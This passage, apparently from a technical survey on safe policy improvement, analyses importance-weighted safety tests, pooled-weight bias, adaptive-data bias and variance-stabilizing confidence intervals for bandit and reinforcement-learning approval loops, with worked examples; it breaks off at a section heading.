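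Even in a single test, $\delta$ limits the probability that an unsafe candidate passes, not the share of approved policies that are unsafe. Suppose 900 of 1000 candidates are unsafe, and the test approves 5 percent of the unsafe candidates and half of the safe ones. It then approves 45 unsafe and 50 safe policies, so about 47 percent of the approved policies are unsafe. If only 100 of the candidates were unsafe, it would approve 5 unsafe and 450 safe policies, and about 1 percent would be unsafe. To judge how far to trust an approved policy, an operator therefore also needs to know how often the search proposes safe candidates and how often the test approves them.

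A mistaken approval does not invalidate later tests, provided the performance limit stays fixed. Running a bad policy does harm, but importance weighting can use its data as well as any other policy's if the action probabilities are known and the coverage requirement is met. Daedalus keeps the limit at the estimated performance of the original policy. If the operator required each candidate to match the most recently approved policy, one mistake would lower the standard for all later candidates.

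### SEA and testing on the training log

In *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020), Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke adapted the approach to search engines and text classification. Their algorithm, SEA, considers a new deployment in every round, where a round is one query or one document. SEA starts by deploying an existing policy and logs its actions and their probabilities. After each round, it updates a second, learned policy by one step of gradient ascent, which changes the policy's parameters slightly in the direction that raises its estimated reward. It then computes a lower bound on the learned policy's reward and an upper bound on the deployed policy's reward. When the lower bound reaches the upper bound, SEA deploys the learned policy.

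The safety theorem states that, at any time $t$, SEA avoids deploying a worse policy with probability at least $1-2\delta$. If both bounds are correct, the learned policy must be at least as good as the deployed one. The proof cites Thomas and colleagues' theorem on capped returns to show that each bound fails with probability at most $\delta$.

That theorem requires independent returns, but the proof omits this condition and does not account for how the candidate was produced. In the pseudocode, SEA adds the latest observation to the log, uses it to update the learned policy and then computes the bounds from the same log, so it tests the candidate on the data that trained it. The cited theorem does not cover this reuse of data or the change of behavior policy after a deployment, so the proof does not establish the guarantee for the algorithm as printed.

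This does not mean that SEA makes too many errors. Each observation moves the policy by only one step, which leaves less room for overfitting than a search over all policies. The deployed policy also comes from the log, but if its estimated performance is too high, the upper bound is too high as well, and SEA is less likely to replace it. Even with a complete proof, the guarantee would cover only one round chosen in advance, and the experiments had up to 10 million rounds, each with a possible deployment.

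Jagerman and colleagues never saw SEA deploy a worse policy in any of their experiments. They also tested a version without confidence bounds, which compares the two estimated averages directly, and found it just as safe. It often learned faster because it did not wait for the intervals to narrow. The experiments therefore give no evidence that the bounds prevented any mistakes. In the hardest ranking tasks, where simulated users clicked almost at random, SEA deployed no new policy.

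SEA could remove the most direct dependence by assigning a random part of the log to testing and never using it for gradient steps. The test data would then influence later candidates only through the deployments, as in Daedalus2. But with a test after every round, the number of possible deployment histories would grow far too quickly for the correction that works with ten batches.

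## Reweighting data pooled from several policies, 1995 to 2026

An importance weight can be very large if the candidate differs from the policy that collected the trajectory. The earlier candidate, which always takes a certain action in one rare situation, had a weight of 200 because the original policy took that action with probability 1/200. Suppose the system has since approved a policy that takes the action half the time in that situation, and each policy collected half of the log. The average probability of the action is then about 0.25. If the operator divides the candidate's probability by this average instead of by the collecting policy's probability, the old trajectory's weight falls from 200 to about 4, and a new one's rises from 2 to about 4.

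### The balance heuristic

Eric Veach and Leonidas Guibas proposed this kind of weight in 1995, in work on computer graphics, and called it the *balance heuristic*. For a log of $n$ trajectories, let $\bar b(\tau)$ be the average of $b_1(\tau), \dots, b_n(\tau)$, the action probabilities of trajectory $\tau$ under each behavior policy. The pooled estimate is

$$\hat v_{\text{pool}} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{\pi(\tau_i)}{\bar b(\tau_i)}\,g(\tau_i).$$

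If the operator chose all the behavior policies in advance, its expected value is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_\tau p(\tau)\,b_i(\tau)\,\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\bar b(\tau)}\,g(\tau) = \sum_\tau p(\tau)\,\bar b(\tau)\,\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\bar b(\tau)}\,g(\tau) = v(\pi).$$

A single term usually has the wrong mean, because $b_i$ and $\bar b$ do not cancel. The errors offset each other only in the sum over all trajectories.

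Pooling never raises the variance compared with *per-round weights*, which divide by the probability under the policy that collected the trajectory. The mean square of a term, averaged over the log, contains the factor $1/\bar b$ with pooling and the average of the $1/b_i$ without it. The reciprocal of an average is at most the average of the reciprocals, so pooling does not raise the mean square. The variance is the mean square minus the squared mean, averaged over the log. Every term has mean $v(\pi)$ under per-round weights, but the pooled means only average to $v(\pi)$, so their squares average to at least $v(\pi)^2$. Pooling therefore subtracts at least as much from a mean square that is no larger.

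In the two-round example, A causes harm half the time and the candidate always takes A. Suppose the system tries A with probability 0.5 in round 1 and 0.1 in round 2, whatever the result of round 1. The variance of the estimated harm rate is then about 1.38 with per-round weights and 0.65 with pooling.

The gain can be much larger when one policy covers the candidate badly. Cornuet, Marin and colleagues (2009) point out in *Adaptive Multiple Importance Sampling* that if one source of data produces weights with infinite variance, its largest weights dominate a simple merger however good the other sources are. With pooled weights, the influence of those large weights fades as better data come in. According to *Implicitly Adaptive Importance Sampling* (2019), the lower variance requires more computation, because the operator has to evaluate the probability of each trajectory under every policy.

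### A denominator that contains the future

When the system approves policies one after another, $\bar b$ includes policies that it chose after seeing the trajectory being weighted. The first trajectory's final weight is therefore unknown when that trajectory comes in, so the weight is not predictable.

In the two-round example, the pooled estimate of harm is the number of harmful trials divided by the sum of the two probabilities of trying A. Under rule R, which retests A after harm, this sum is $0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4$ after a harmful first round and $0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6$ otherwise. Under rule W, which withdraws A after harm, the sum is $0.6$ after a harmful first round and $1.4$ otherwise.

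| Round 1 | Round 2 | Probability under R | Pooled estimate under R | Probability under W | Pooled estimate under W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| harm | harm | 0.1125 | 1.43 | 0.0125 | 3.33 |
| harm | none | 0.1375 | 0.71 | 0.2375 | 1.67 |
| none | harm | 0.0375 | 1.67 | 0.3375 | 0.71 |
| none | none | 0.7125 | 0 | 0.4125 | 0 |

The expected estimate is $9/28 \approx 0.321$ under rule R and $19/28 \approx 0.679$ under rule W. Per-round weights gave the true value of 0.5 under both rules.

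All of the bias comes from the first round. Under rule R, harm in round 1 is always divided by the large denominator, so that round contributes $0.25/1.4 \approx 0.179$ to the expected estimate. If the second policy had been chosen by a coin flip with the same odds, independently of the result, the first round would contribute 0.357 and the expected estimate would total 0.5. The second round contributes 0.143 in either case, because its denominator contains only policies that the system had already chosen.

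Rule R errs in the unsafe direction. If the limit on harm is 0.4, the expected estimate is below the limit although the true rate is above it. The pooled estimate tends to be too low when a high outcome makes the same action more frequent later. A system that favors actions with high past rewards therefore tends to underestimate their rewards, which makes a test on rewards cautious. Withdrawing an action after harm also makes the test cautious, because it inflates the estimate of harm. The unsafe error can arise without deliberate retesting. If misleading headlines attract clicks and the system optimizes for clicks, harmful trials lead to more of the same headlines, as under rule R.

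Larger batches reduce the bias and the random error at the same rate. Suppose each round has 400 trajectories, and the second policy tries A with probability 0.9 if the first batch contains more harm than expected and 0.1 otherwise. The bias is then about −0.008 and the standard deviation about 0.032. With 40,000 trajectories per round, both are a tenth as large, so the bias is still about a quarter of the standard deviation.

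In *Reusing Trajectories in Policy Gradients Enables Fast Convergence*, Montenegro, Mansutti and colleagues (2025) call this *cross-time bias* and distinguish it from *target bias*, which arises when the candidate depends on the old data, as in Daedalus2. Cross-time bias comes from the estimator alone, so it remains even if the operator fixed the candidate before the first trajectory.

### Adaptive multiple importance sampling

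Statisticians met the same problem in numerical integration. There the target is a probability distribution that is hard to sample from, such as the plausible values of a genetic model's parameters given the data. The algorithm draws points from an easier *proposal distribution*, which plays the part of the behavior policy, and reweights them. Cornuet and colleagues' algorithm, AMIS, repeats three steps:

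1. Draw a batch of points from the current proposal.
2. Recompute the weights of all points, old and new, with the balance heuristic over all proposals so far.
3. Fit the next proposal to the entire weighted sample.

On a banana-shaped test distribution in 20 dimensions, adaptive multiple importance sampling (AMIS) estimated the average of the first coordinate with a mean squared error of 0.0084, compared with 0.032 for a similar algorithm with per-round weights. The experiment used only ten repetitions, and half of the 200,000 points came from the starting distribution, which limited how much later proposals could change the denominators of the weights. In a population genetics problem, AMIS took about 20 minutes to produce results that took a standard simulation method about two hours.

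Cornuet and colleagues acknowledge that adaptation biases the estimate, because the weight of each point depends on later draws. They could prove convergence only for the case where the last batch grows without limit and all earlier batches stay fixed. They also mention a simple way to remove the bias by choosing the proposals with a separate series of simulations. Given that series, the proposals are fixed, so the original proof of unbiasedness applies. An approval loop could do the same by basing its approvals on trajectories that the later test never uses.

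Marin, Pudlo and Sedki (2012), in *Consistency of the Adaptive Multiple Importance Sampling*, proved convergence for a modified algorithm that fits each new proposal only to the latest batch, using per-round weights, and pools all the points once at the end. The per-round weights have the right mean given the history, so errors from earlier batches do not accumulate in the fitting. The size $N_t$ of batch $t$ must also grow fast enough that the sum of $1/N_t$ is finite, which is true for $N_t = t^2$ but not for equal batches.

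Under these and some technical conditions, the proposals almost surely approach one fixed distribution. The pooled denominator therefore approaches a fixed function, and the final estimate approaches the true value. But after any finite number of stages, the final weights still include later proposals, and the theorem does not provide the bound on the remaining error that a safety test needs.

### How OPTIMIST obtains its bound

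OPTIMIST is a reinforcement learning algorithm that runs one policy per trajectory, always the one with the highest upper confidence bound on its performance. Papini, Metelli and colleagues (2019), in *Optimistic Policy Optimization via Multiple Importance Sampling*, compute these bounds from pooled weights. Their main quantity is the mean square of the pooled weight under the average behavior policy,

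$$d = \sum_\tau p(\tau)\,\frac{\pi(\tau)^2}{\bar b(\tau)}.$$

The algorithm cuts off weights at $c = \sqrt{nd/\ln(1/\delta)}$. For independent trajectories from given policies and returns between 0 and 1, the truncated estimate $\check v$ satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\check v \le v(\pi) + \Big(\sqrt2+\tfrac13\Big)\sqrt{\frac{d\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The constants match a sharp form of Bernstein's inequality, the counterpart of Freedman's for independent terms. Bernstein's inequality limits the upward error of an average of $n$ terms with variance at most $d$ and maximum $c$ to $\sqrt{2d\ln(1/\delta)/n} + c\ln(1/\delta)/(3n)$. With the chosen $c$, the second part of this sum equals one third of the square root in the theorem. Truncation can only lower the estimate, by at most $d/c$ on average, so the bound on downward errors has $4/3$ in place of $1/3$.

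For the candidate with the rare action, given 2000 trajectories from the original policy, $d$ is about 2. At $\delta = 0.05$, the radius of a lower bound on reward is about 0.096, compared with 0.226 from Freedman's inequality without truncation.

OPTIMIST chooses every policy using earlier returns, but the theorem assumes independent samples from policies fixed in advance. With finitely many policies, the algorithm divides the error probability among all policies and rounds, so it may pick any policy at any time. This does not correct the weights, whose denominators still contain later policies. Since OPTIMIST tends to choose policies that earned high returns again, its estimates may be too low, which is a problem for upper bounds. Papini and colleagues measured regret and returns in their experiments, but not how often the bounds failed.

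Azize and Gaizi (2021), in *Conservative Optimistic Policy Optimization via Multiple Importance Sampling*, turn the bound into a safety test. Their algorithm runs the policy OPTIMIST selects only if lower confidence bounds indicate that total expected performance will stay above a fixed fraction of a known baseline policy's, and otherwise runs the baseline. They state that the constraint holds in all rounds with probability at least $1-\delta$, but this guarantee relies on OPTIMIST's bounds, so it has the same gap.

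In the inventory experiment, with a required share of 90 percent, the constrained algorithm stayed close to the baseline while plain OPTIMIST did worse than the baseline. This is weak evidence that the bounds are correct, because an algorithm that keeps falling back on the baseline can meet the constraint even if its bounds are wrong.

### Repairs that keep the weights predictable

If the denominator of each trajectory's weight averages only over the policies known at the time, the weights are predictable but the estimate remains biased. In the two-round example, the estimate's mean is 0.393 under rule R and 0.512 under rule W. Even when the operator fixes the policies in advance, the errors of the separate terms no longer offset each other, because the terms have different denominators.

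One can see what a valid repair needs by writing the estimate as

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \beta_i(\tau_i)\,\frac{\pi(\tau_i)}{b_i(\tau_i)}\,g(\tau_i),$$

where $\beta_i(\tau)$ is the share that the $i$th trajectory contributes to the estimate for trajectories of type $\tau$. If $\beta_i$ is predictable, the term has conditional mean $\sum_\tau p(\tau)\pi(\tau)\beta_i(\tau)g(\tau)$. If the shares also add up to 1 for every $\tau$, these conditional means add up to $v(\pi)$. The estimation error is then a sum of martingale differences, and Freedman's inequality applies. The balance heuristic uses $\beta_i = b_i/(n\bar b)$. These shares add up to 1 but are not predictable. Omitting the later policies makes them predictable, but they no longer add up to 1.

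Per-round weights, with $\beta_i = 1/n$, meet both conditions, but policies that cover the candidate poorly add variance. Variance-stabilizing weights are meant to reduce this variance by giving noisy rounds less influence.

The operator can also pool policies before collecting the data. Suppose the system draws one of several approved policies at random for each trajectory, with known probabilities. The mixture is then a predictable behavior policy, and its probabilities form the denominator of the importance weights. If half the draws go to the original policy and half to the one that takes the rare action half the time, the largest weight is about 4, as with the balance heuristic, and the estimate is unbiased. This only helps with new data, and it requires the operator to keep running old policies.

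Montenegro and colleagues keep the old data and use constant shares. Because per-round weights can be huge, they replace each weight $w$ with

$$\frac{1}{(1-\lambda)/w+\lambda},$$

which cannot exceed $1/\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.05$, a weight of 200 becomes about 18 and a weight of 1 stays the same. Weights below 1 rise slightly, so a lower bound on performance has to allow for this bias.

Their algorithm estimates the direction in which to change a policy's parameters, and they bound the error of this estimate with Freedman's inequality. The bound shrinks as the inverse square root of the total number of trajectories from all the rounds in use. It holds at finite sample sizes if the batches are large enough and the mean square of the weights between any two policies stays below a known constant. The target policy depends on the same data, so they prove the bound for all policies in a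 region that must contain the target policy.

### Weighted importance sampling

Weighted importance sampling keeps the per-round weights $w_i = \pi(\tau_i)/b_i(\tau_i)$ but divides by their sum:

$$\hat v_{\text{WIS}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,g(\tau_i)}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Cornuet and colleagues need this form because they know their target distribution only up to a constant factor, which cancels in the ratio. In a safety test, where the probabilities are usually known, the form is useful because the estimate is an average of observed returns, so it always lies between 0 and 1 and often varies less.

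Weighted importance sampling is biased at finite $n$, even with independent data. Suppose action A always earns 1 and B always earns 0, the behavior policy picks each half the time, and the candidate takes A with probability 0.1, so the candidate's value is 0.1. With one trajectory, the weight cancels and the estimate is that trajectory's return, so its mean is 0.5, the value of the behavior policy. The mean is 0.3 with two trajectories and 0.118 with ten. The bias disappears as $n$ grows, but in small samples it makes this poor candidate look better than it is, which is the error a performance test should prevent.

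Azuma's and Freedman's inequalities do not apply directly, because each term of the ratio contains the total weight, including weights from later trajectories. But they do apply after a rearrangement. If at least one weight is positive, the estimate exceeds $v(\pi)$ by $\varepsilon$ or more exactly when

$$\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\big(g(\tau_i)-v(\pi)-\varepsilon\big) \ge 0.$$

When the behavior policy covers the candidate, $w_i$ has conditional mean 1, so each term has conditional mean $-\varepsilon$. If the weights never exceed $w_{\max}$, each term also lies in an interval of width $w_{\max}$. For fixed $n$ and a fixed candidate, the martingale version of Hoeffding's bound therefore gives

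$$P(\hat v_{\text{WIS}} - v(\pi) \ge \varepsilon) \le \exp\Big(-\frac{2n\varepsilon^2}{w_{\max}^2}\Big).$$

Here the operator may set the estimate to zero if all the weights are zero. The bound accounts for the estimate's bias and still holds when approvals change the behavior policy. Freedman's inequality can be applied in the same way. Under the candidate, the mean square of $g - v(\pi) - \varepsilon$ is at most $1/4 + \varepsilon^2$, so each term has variance at most $w_{\max}(1/4+\varepsilon^2)$. For $w_{\max} = 20$, $n = 2000$ and an error probability of 0.05, the radius is about 0.137, compared with 0.255 for ordinary importance sampling.

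This gain requires full coverage. Suppose the candidate takes A, which earns 1, half the time and otherwise takes an action that earns 0 and that no behavior policy ever tried. The log contains only A. Ordinary importance sampling gives each trajectory a weight of 0.5 and correctly estimates 0.5. Weighted importance sampling normalizes the weights, which cancels the 0.5, and returns 1. Missing coverage therefore makes a performance test unsafe with weighted importance sampling but conservative with ordinary importance sampling.

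Approvals alone can also bias the ratio. In the two-round example, the ratio's mean among runs that tried A at least once is 0.446 under rule R and 0.531 under rule W. It would be exactly 0.5 if the operator had fixed the policies in advance.

### Evaluation from several loggers

Research on recommendation systems treats pooling as evaluation from multiple *loggers*, which are existing policies with recorded action probabilities. The basic results assume that the number of observations from each logger does not depend on the data. In 2017, Agarwal and colleagues showed that, under this assumption, pooled weights never increase the variance and only the average of the loggers has to cover the candidate. In 2021, Kallus and colleagues derived the smallest variance that any regular estimator can reach in large samples from a fixed set of loggers, and constructed an estimator that attains it.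 Unlike this optimality result, the unbiasedness of pooled weights for fixed loggers holds at every sample size.

Biswas and Zhu (2026), in *Adaptive Budgeted Data Acquisition for Robust Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Loggers*, keep the loggers fixed but let the data influence how often each one runs. Each observation has a price, and their algorithm repeatedly buys one from the affordable logger expected to reduce variance most per unit of cost, based on the rewards so far. It pools all observations at the end, so the denominator depends on rewards that came in after many of the observations.

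Biswas and Zhu prove that the share of observations from each logger approaches a fixed optimal value as the budget grows. Dividing by the average policy at these limiting shares makes the errors martingale differences, and a martingale central limit theorem applies. They show that using the actual shares instead changes the estimate by a negligible fraction of its standard deviation. Under further conditions on the fitted reward model, the usual normal confidence intervals are valid in the limit. The theorem gives no error rate for a finite budget.

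The argument requires the shares to converge to values that the data do not influence, which may not happen in an approval loop. In the example with two large batches, the first batch determines whether the second policy tries A with probability 0.9 or 0.1, so the final mixture remains random however large the batches are. The bias then stays at about a quarter of the standard deviation, and the error rate of a normal confidence interval centered on the pooled estimate does not converge to its stated level.

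## Bias and failed intervals in adaptively collected data, 2018 to 2026

The simplest estimate of an action's performance is the unweighted average outcome over every trajectory in which the system took that action. This average is unbiased if the policies were fixed in advance, but it can be biased on *adaptively collected data*, where the sampling rule changed in response to earlier data. Importance weights remove the bias, but the usual confidence interval based on the normal distribution can still fail.

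### How the plain average becomes biased

In the two-round example, action A causes harm half the time. Rule R makes a second trial likely after a harmful first trial, and rule W makes it unlikely. The table covers the runs in which the system tried A at least once.

| Round 1 | Probability under R | Expected average harm under R | Probability under W | Expected average harm under W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
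| A, harm | 0.25 | 0.775 | 0.25 | 0.975 |
| A, no harm | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.25 | 0.225 |
| other action, then A in round 2 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.5 |

Weighting by the probabilities gives an expected average of $0.225/0.55 \approx 0.409$ under rule R and $0.525/0.95 \approx 0.553$ under rule W, although the true rate is 0.5. Under rule R, a harmful first trial usually leads to a second one, which pulls the average from 1 toward 0.5. A harmless first trial rarely leads to a second, so the average usually stays at zero.

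*Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* expresses the bias in one formula. Let $N$ be the number of trials of an action, $\bar Y$ their average outcome and $v$ the true mean. Each trial adds $v$ to the expected total, whatever led the system to make it, so $E[N\bar Y] = v\,E[N]$. If every run has at least one trial, it follows that

$$E[\bar Y] - v = -\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\bar Y, N)}{E[N]}.$$

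The average is too low if high averages tend to come with many trials, and too high if they tend to come with few. Among the runs with a trial under rule R, the covariance between the average and the number of trials is 0.132 and the mean number of trials is 1.45, so the bias is −0.132/1.45 = −0.091.

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved that the sample mean of every action has negative or zero bias at a fixed sample size if the selection rule meets two conditions. A higher average must never make an action less likely to be selected, and the results of an action that is not selected must not affect the choice among the others. Many common bandit algorithms meet both conditions. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* proves the same result under a weaker condition called optimistic sampling, where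 raising one outcome of an action never reduces the number of times that action is tried.

The bias can differ between actions. Nie and colleagues analyze two actions that succeed with probabilities $v_1$ and $v_2$. The system tries each once and gives a third trial to the one with the better result, or to the first if they tie. The biases are $-\tfrac12 v_1(1-v_1)v_2$ for the first action and $-\tfrac12 v_2(1-v_2)(1-v_1)$ for the second. If both succeed with probability 0.8, these are −0.064 and −0.016, so the second action looks better by 0.048 on average although they are equally good.

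Nie and colleagues found biases between −0.25 and −0.37 after 8 to 40 trials in simulations with two or five actions and normally distributed outcomes of standard deviation 1. The bias almost disappears in long runs if the algorithm keeps exploring at random, but a purely greedy algorithm still had a bias of about −0.2 after 1000 trials, because it may abandon an action after an unlucky start and never correct its estimate.

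### When the bias makes a safety test lenient

As with the pooled estimate, a test for harm is too lenient if the system tries an action more often after it causes harm. A test against a fixed minimum reward is cautious if the system favors actions with high rewards, because it underestimates those rewards. But underestimating rewards becomes unsafe if the operator sets the minimum at the plain average reward of the policy in service, because an underestimate there lowers the standard for the candidate.

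Selecting an action for its high average can change the bias from negative to positive. If ten actions are equally good and each has an independent, normally distributed average, the highest average is expected to be about 1.5 standard deviations above the true value. Adaptive sampling and selection often occur together, which makes it hard to predict which effect is larger. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* shows that the bias is always upward for the action chosen by lil'UCB, an algorithm that searches for the best action and stops when one action's trials reach a preset multiple of all the others' combined. That action may therefore earn less after deployment than its logged average.

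Nie and colleagues compare ways of removing the bias. With data splitting, the system draws two outcomes at every selection, uses one for its later decisions and keeps the other for estimation. The average of the held-out outcomes is unbiased, but for the same total number of trials its mean squared error was 1 to 35 percent higher than that of the biased average. A likelihood method that accounts for the selection rule left 2 to 18 percent of the bias in the same short runs and usually reduced the squared error. This method requires knowing the rule and adding random noise to the system's choices. Importance weighting also removed the bias, but its squared error was 2.4 to 4 times that of the biased average.

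### Why normal intervals fail

Most confidence intervals in applied work extend a fixed number of standard errors from the estimate, on the assumption that the error is roughly normal. The central limit theorem justifies this assumption for large samples of independent data. The martingale version of the theorem requires that no single term dominate the sum and that the ratio of the accumulated conditional variance $V_n$ to its expected value approach 1. Adaptive sampling can violate the second condition by leaving $V_n$ random however much data is collected.

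*Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a trial of two actions whose outcomes are standard normal. In the first half, the system picks each action with probability 0.5. In the second half, it gives probability 0.9 to the action with the higher average so far.

Each term in the importance-weighted estimate of the first action has a conditional variance of 1 divided by the probability of choosing that action. Averaged over the trial, this variance is $(2 + 1.11)/2 \approx 1.56$ if the action looked good halfway through and $(2+10)/2 = 6$ if it looked bad. Each case has probability one half at every sample size, so the estimate follows a mixture of a narrow and a wide distribution.

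Dividing by the estimated standard error does not solve the problem, because the standard error depends on the first-half result. A high first-half result leads to a small standard error, which makes the excess look significant. The table shows large-sample error rates for this design, using one-sided bounds with a nominal error rate of 5 percent. Its last row previews the estimator that Hadad and colleagues propose.

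| Estimate of the first action's value | Lower bound lies above the true value | Upper bound lies below the true value |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 4.4% | 5.6% |
| Importance-weighted average | 5.9% | 4.1% |
| Variance-stabilized average | 5.0% | 5.0% |

The plain average also has a negative bias of about 18 percent of its standard deviation at every sample size. In each row the two error rates add up to 10 percent, the nominal rate for a two-sided 90 percent interval. A simulation that measured only two-sided coverage would therefore not reveal the problem, even though a safety test relies on only one side.

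These deviations are small, but an approval loop can produce larger ones. In the earlier example, the behavior policy takes A in one trajectory out of 20, and the candidate always takes A. After the first batch, the operator computes a normal 95 percent lower bound from the weighted returns and deploys the candidate if the bound exceeds 0.5, the candidate's true value. The operator then collects a second batch of the same size, whether or not the candidate was deployed, and computes the final bound from both batches. Deploying the candidate cuts the variance of a weighted return from 9.75 to 0.25, so an error in the first batch mostly persists.

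With large batches, the final lower bound exceeds the true value in about 7.4 percent of runs instead of 5 percent. Adding more batches raises this rate further, toward the error rate of repeated tests.

### Experiments with batched bandits

*Inference for Batched Bandits* (Zhang, Janson and Murphy, 2020) studies systems that keep their action probabilities fixed within a batch and update them between batches. It estimates the *margin*, the difference in expected reward between two actions, by the difference between their plain average rewards.

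If one action is better, common algorithms with a minimum amount of exploration soon choose it at a predictable rate, so the variance stabilizes and the estimate is normal in the limit. If the actions are equally good, the algorithm favors one by chance, and the share of times it chooses each action remains random however large the batches are. Zhang and colleagues prove that the estimate is then not normal in the limit for Thompson sampling, upper-confidence-bound algorithms and greedy algorithms with random exploration.

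Exact ties are rare in practice, but near-ties cause the same problem. For any batch size, the normal approximation is poor when the margin is small enough. In an approval loop, the margin is likely to be small when a new policy only slightly modifies the current one.

In their main simulation, Zhang and colleagues gave two actions the same mean reward and normal noise, collected 25 observations per batch, and kept each action's selection probability between 0.1 and 0.9. Across 100,000 simulated experiments, the ordinary test for a nonzero margin produced false alarms more often than its nominal rate of 5 percent. For a much simpler case, two large batches of Thompson sampling with the same probability limits, a direct calculation gives an error rate of about 5.3 percent, so a single update raises the error rate only slightly.

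The cutoffs of the faulty tests were raised until the simulated error rate was correct, so that the tests could be compared on how well they detect real differences. An operator cannot do this in a real experiment, because the right cutoff depends on the unknown rewards and noise.

The results also matter for the t-test and bootstrap versions of the safety tests from 2015. The error that a random variance causes in these tests does not shrink as the sample grows, unlike the error from skewed returns in independent data. An ordinary bootstrap resamples the recorded trajectories as if the behavior policies had been fixed, so the resamples omit the approvals that made the variance random. Replaying the whole loop on simulated data is also unreliable, because the simulation must assume some margin, and near a tie a small error in that margin changes how often each policy runs. Zhang and colleagues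 note that the bootstrap needs the kind of uniform convergence that fails here.

One remedy is to analyze each batch separately. Action probabilities are fixed within a batch, so the difference between the two actions' average rewards in batch $t$, divided by its standard error, is approximately standard normal regardless of what happened in earlier batches. Call this ratio $z_t$. With $T$ batches, the statistic $(z_1 + \dots + z_T)/\sqrt T$ is also approximately standard normal, because each batch contributes a variance of 1. The test remains valid when the rewards of both actions drift together from batch to batch. Its error rates were reliable even in small samples, but it had slightly less power than the best alternative when rewards did not drift.

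### Weights that stabilize the variance

Hadad and colleagues apply the same principle to single observations. Let $e_t$ be the known probability that the system takes action A in round $t$, and let $\hat m_t$ be a prediction of A's outcome based only on earlier data. If the system takes A and observes outcome $Y_t$, the score is

$$\Gamma_t = \hat m_t + \frac{Y_t - \hat m_t}{e_t},$$

and otherwise it is $\hat m_t$. Given the history, its mean is the true value $v$ even if the prediction is poor. This is the importance-weighted return with a correction that reduces its variance. *Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments* (2026) uses the same score to estimate the average outcome that the actual participants would have had under an action.

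The final estimate is a weighted average of the scores with *evaluation weights* $h_t$:

$$\hat v_h = \frac{\sum_t h_t \Gamma_t}{\sum_t h_t}.$$

The evaluation weights must be predictable. They reduce the influence of rounds in which A was unlikely, because a score from such a round is noisy. If the predictions are accurate, the accumulated conditional variance of $\sum_t h_t(\Gamma_t - v)$ is proportional to $\sum_t h_t^2/e_t$. Hadad and colleagues choose the $h_t$ so that this sum is always exactly 1. At each round, they give the new observation a share $\lambda_t$ of the variance that is still unallocated:

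$$\frac{h_t^2}{e_t} = \Big(1 - \sum_{s<t}\frac{h_s^2}{e_s}\Big)\lambda_t.$$

The last of the $T$ rounds receives the remaining variance. The simplest choice, $\lambda_t = 1/(T-t+1)$, divides the variance equally among the rounds and gives $h_t = \sqrt{e_t/T}$.

In the trial with two halves, the evaluation weights are proportional to $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$ in the first half and to 0.95 or 0.32 in the second. The variance of the estimate, multiplied by the number of rounds, is about 1.46 if the action looked good at half-time and 3.82 if it looked bad, compared with 1.56 and 6 for plain importance weighting. The first two variances differ only because the denominator $\sum_t h_t$ differs. The numerator of the error has the same conditional variance in both cases, so the error divided by its standard error is normal in the limit. The random denominator causes a small bias, which disappears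 as the sample grows.

The theorem requires weights for which the effective sample size grows without limit, the accumulated variance stabilizes, and no small group of observations dominates. Variance-stabilizing weights meet all three conditions under mild limits on $\lambda_t$, as long as the probability of the action falls no faster than $t^{-\alpha}$ for some $\alpha$ below 1. Outcomes must come from a fixed distribution, and either the predictions must converge to the true mean or the action probabilities must converge.

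Hadad and colleagues tested their method with three actions and Thompson sampling in experiments of up to 100,000 rounds, each simulated 100,000 times. The mean rewards were equal in one setting, 0.1 apart in another and 0.5 apart in the third. Normal 95 percent intervals around the stabilized estimates had roughly correct coverage, even in the setting with the largest differences, where the worst action was chosen in only about 50 of the 100,000 rounds. The same intervals around the plain average covered the true value far too rarely when the differences were small or absent.

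A variant called two-point allocation had smaller errors than equal shares, because it gives even less influence to observations with large importance weights. It uses Thompson sampling's current probability for an action to estimate how often the algorithm will choose that action later.

The same idea improves the finite-sample bounds for importance-weighted returns $X_i$. Let $w_i$ be the largest importance weight possible under the behavior policy of trajectory $i$, which is known before the trajectory is collected, and set $h_i = 1/\sqrt{w_i}$. Each term $h_i(X_i - v)$ then has conditional variance at most 1, regardless of which policies the loop approved, so Freedman's inequality can use the sample size $n$ as its bound on the total variance.

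With 2000 trajectories, maximum weights of at most 20 and an error probability of 0.05, the inequality limits $\sum_i h_i(X_i - v)$ to about 114, and dividing by $\sum_i h_i$ gives the radius. If the original policy collected all the data, the radius is 0.255, the same as without evaluation weights. If the candidate collected half the data, so that the evaluation weights for that half are 1, the radius falls to 0.093. Without evaluation weights, an operator who had to allow for the worst case in advance would still have a radius of 0.255.

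### Policies that depend on the situation

When action probabilities depend on the situation, an action can be common for some users and rare for others. The variance of the next score is then an average over situations the system has not yet seen and is harder to stabilize. In 2021, two groups extended the normal intervals to this contextual setting for a candidate fixed in advance. Zhan and colleagues used predictable weights that can vary with the situation, and Bibaut and colleagues stabilized the scores with a running estimate of their conditional standard deviation.

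Both methods limit how quickly exploration may fade. According to Whitehouse, Brunskill and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments*, Zhan and colleagues' method requires action probabilities of at least the order of $t^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ below 1/2. Bibaut and colleagues' method allows $\alpha$ up to 1/2, but only up to 1/3 if the variance estimate must also converge. At trajectory 10,000, exponents of 1/2 and 1/3 correspond to probabilities of about 1 percent and 4.6 percent. If a loop switches to a policy that never takes some action, and the next candidate does take it, the loop meets neither method's requirement.

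### What narrower intervals cost

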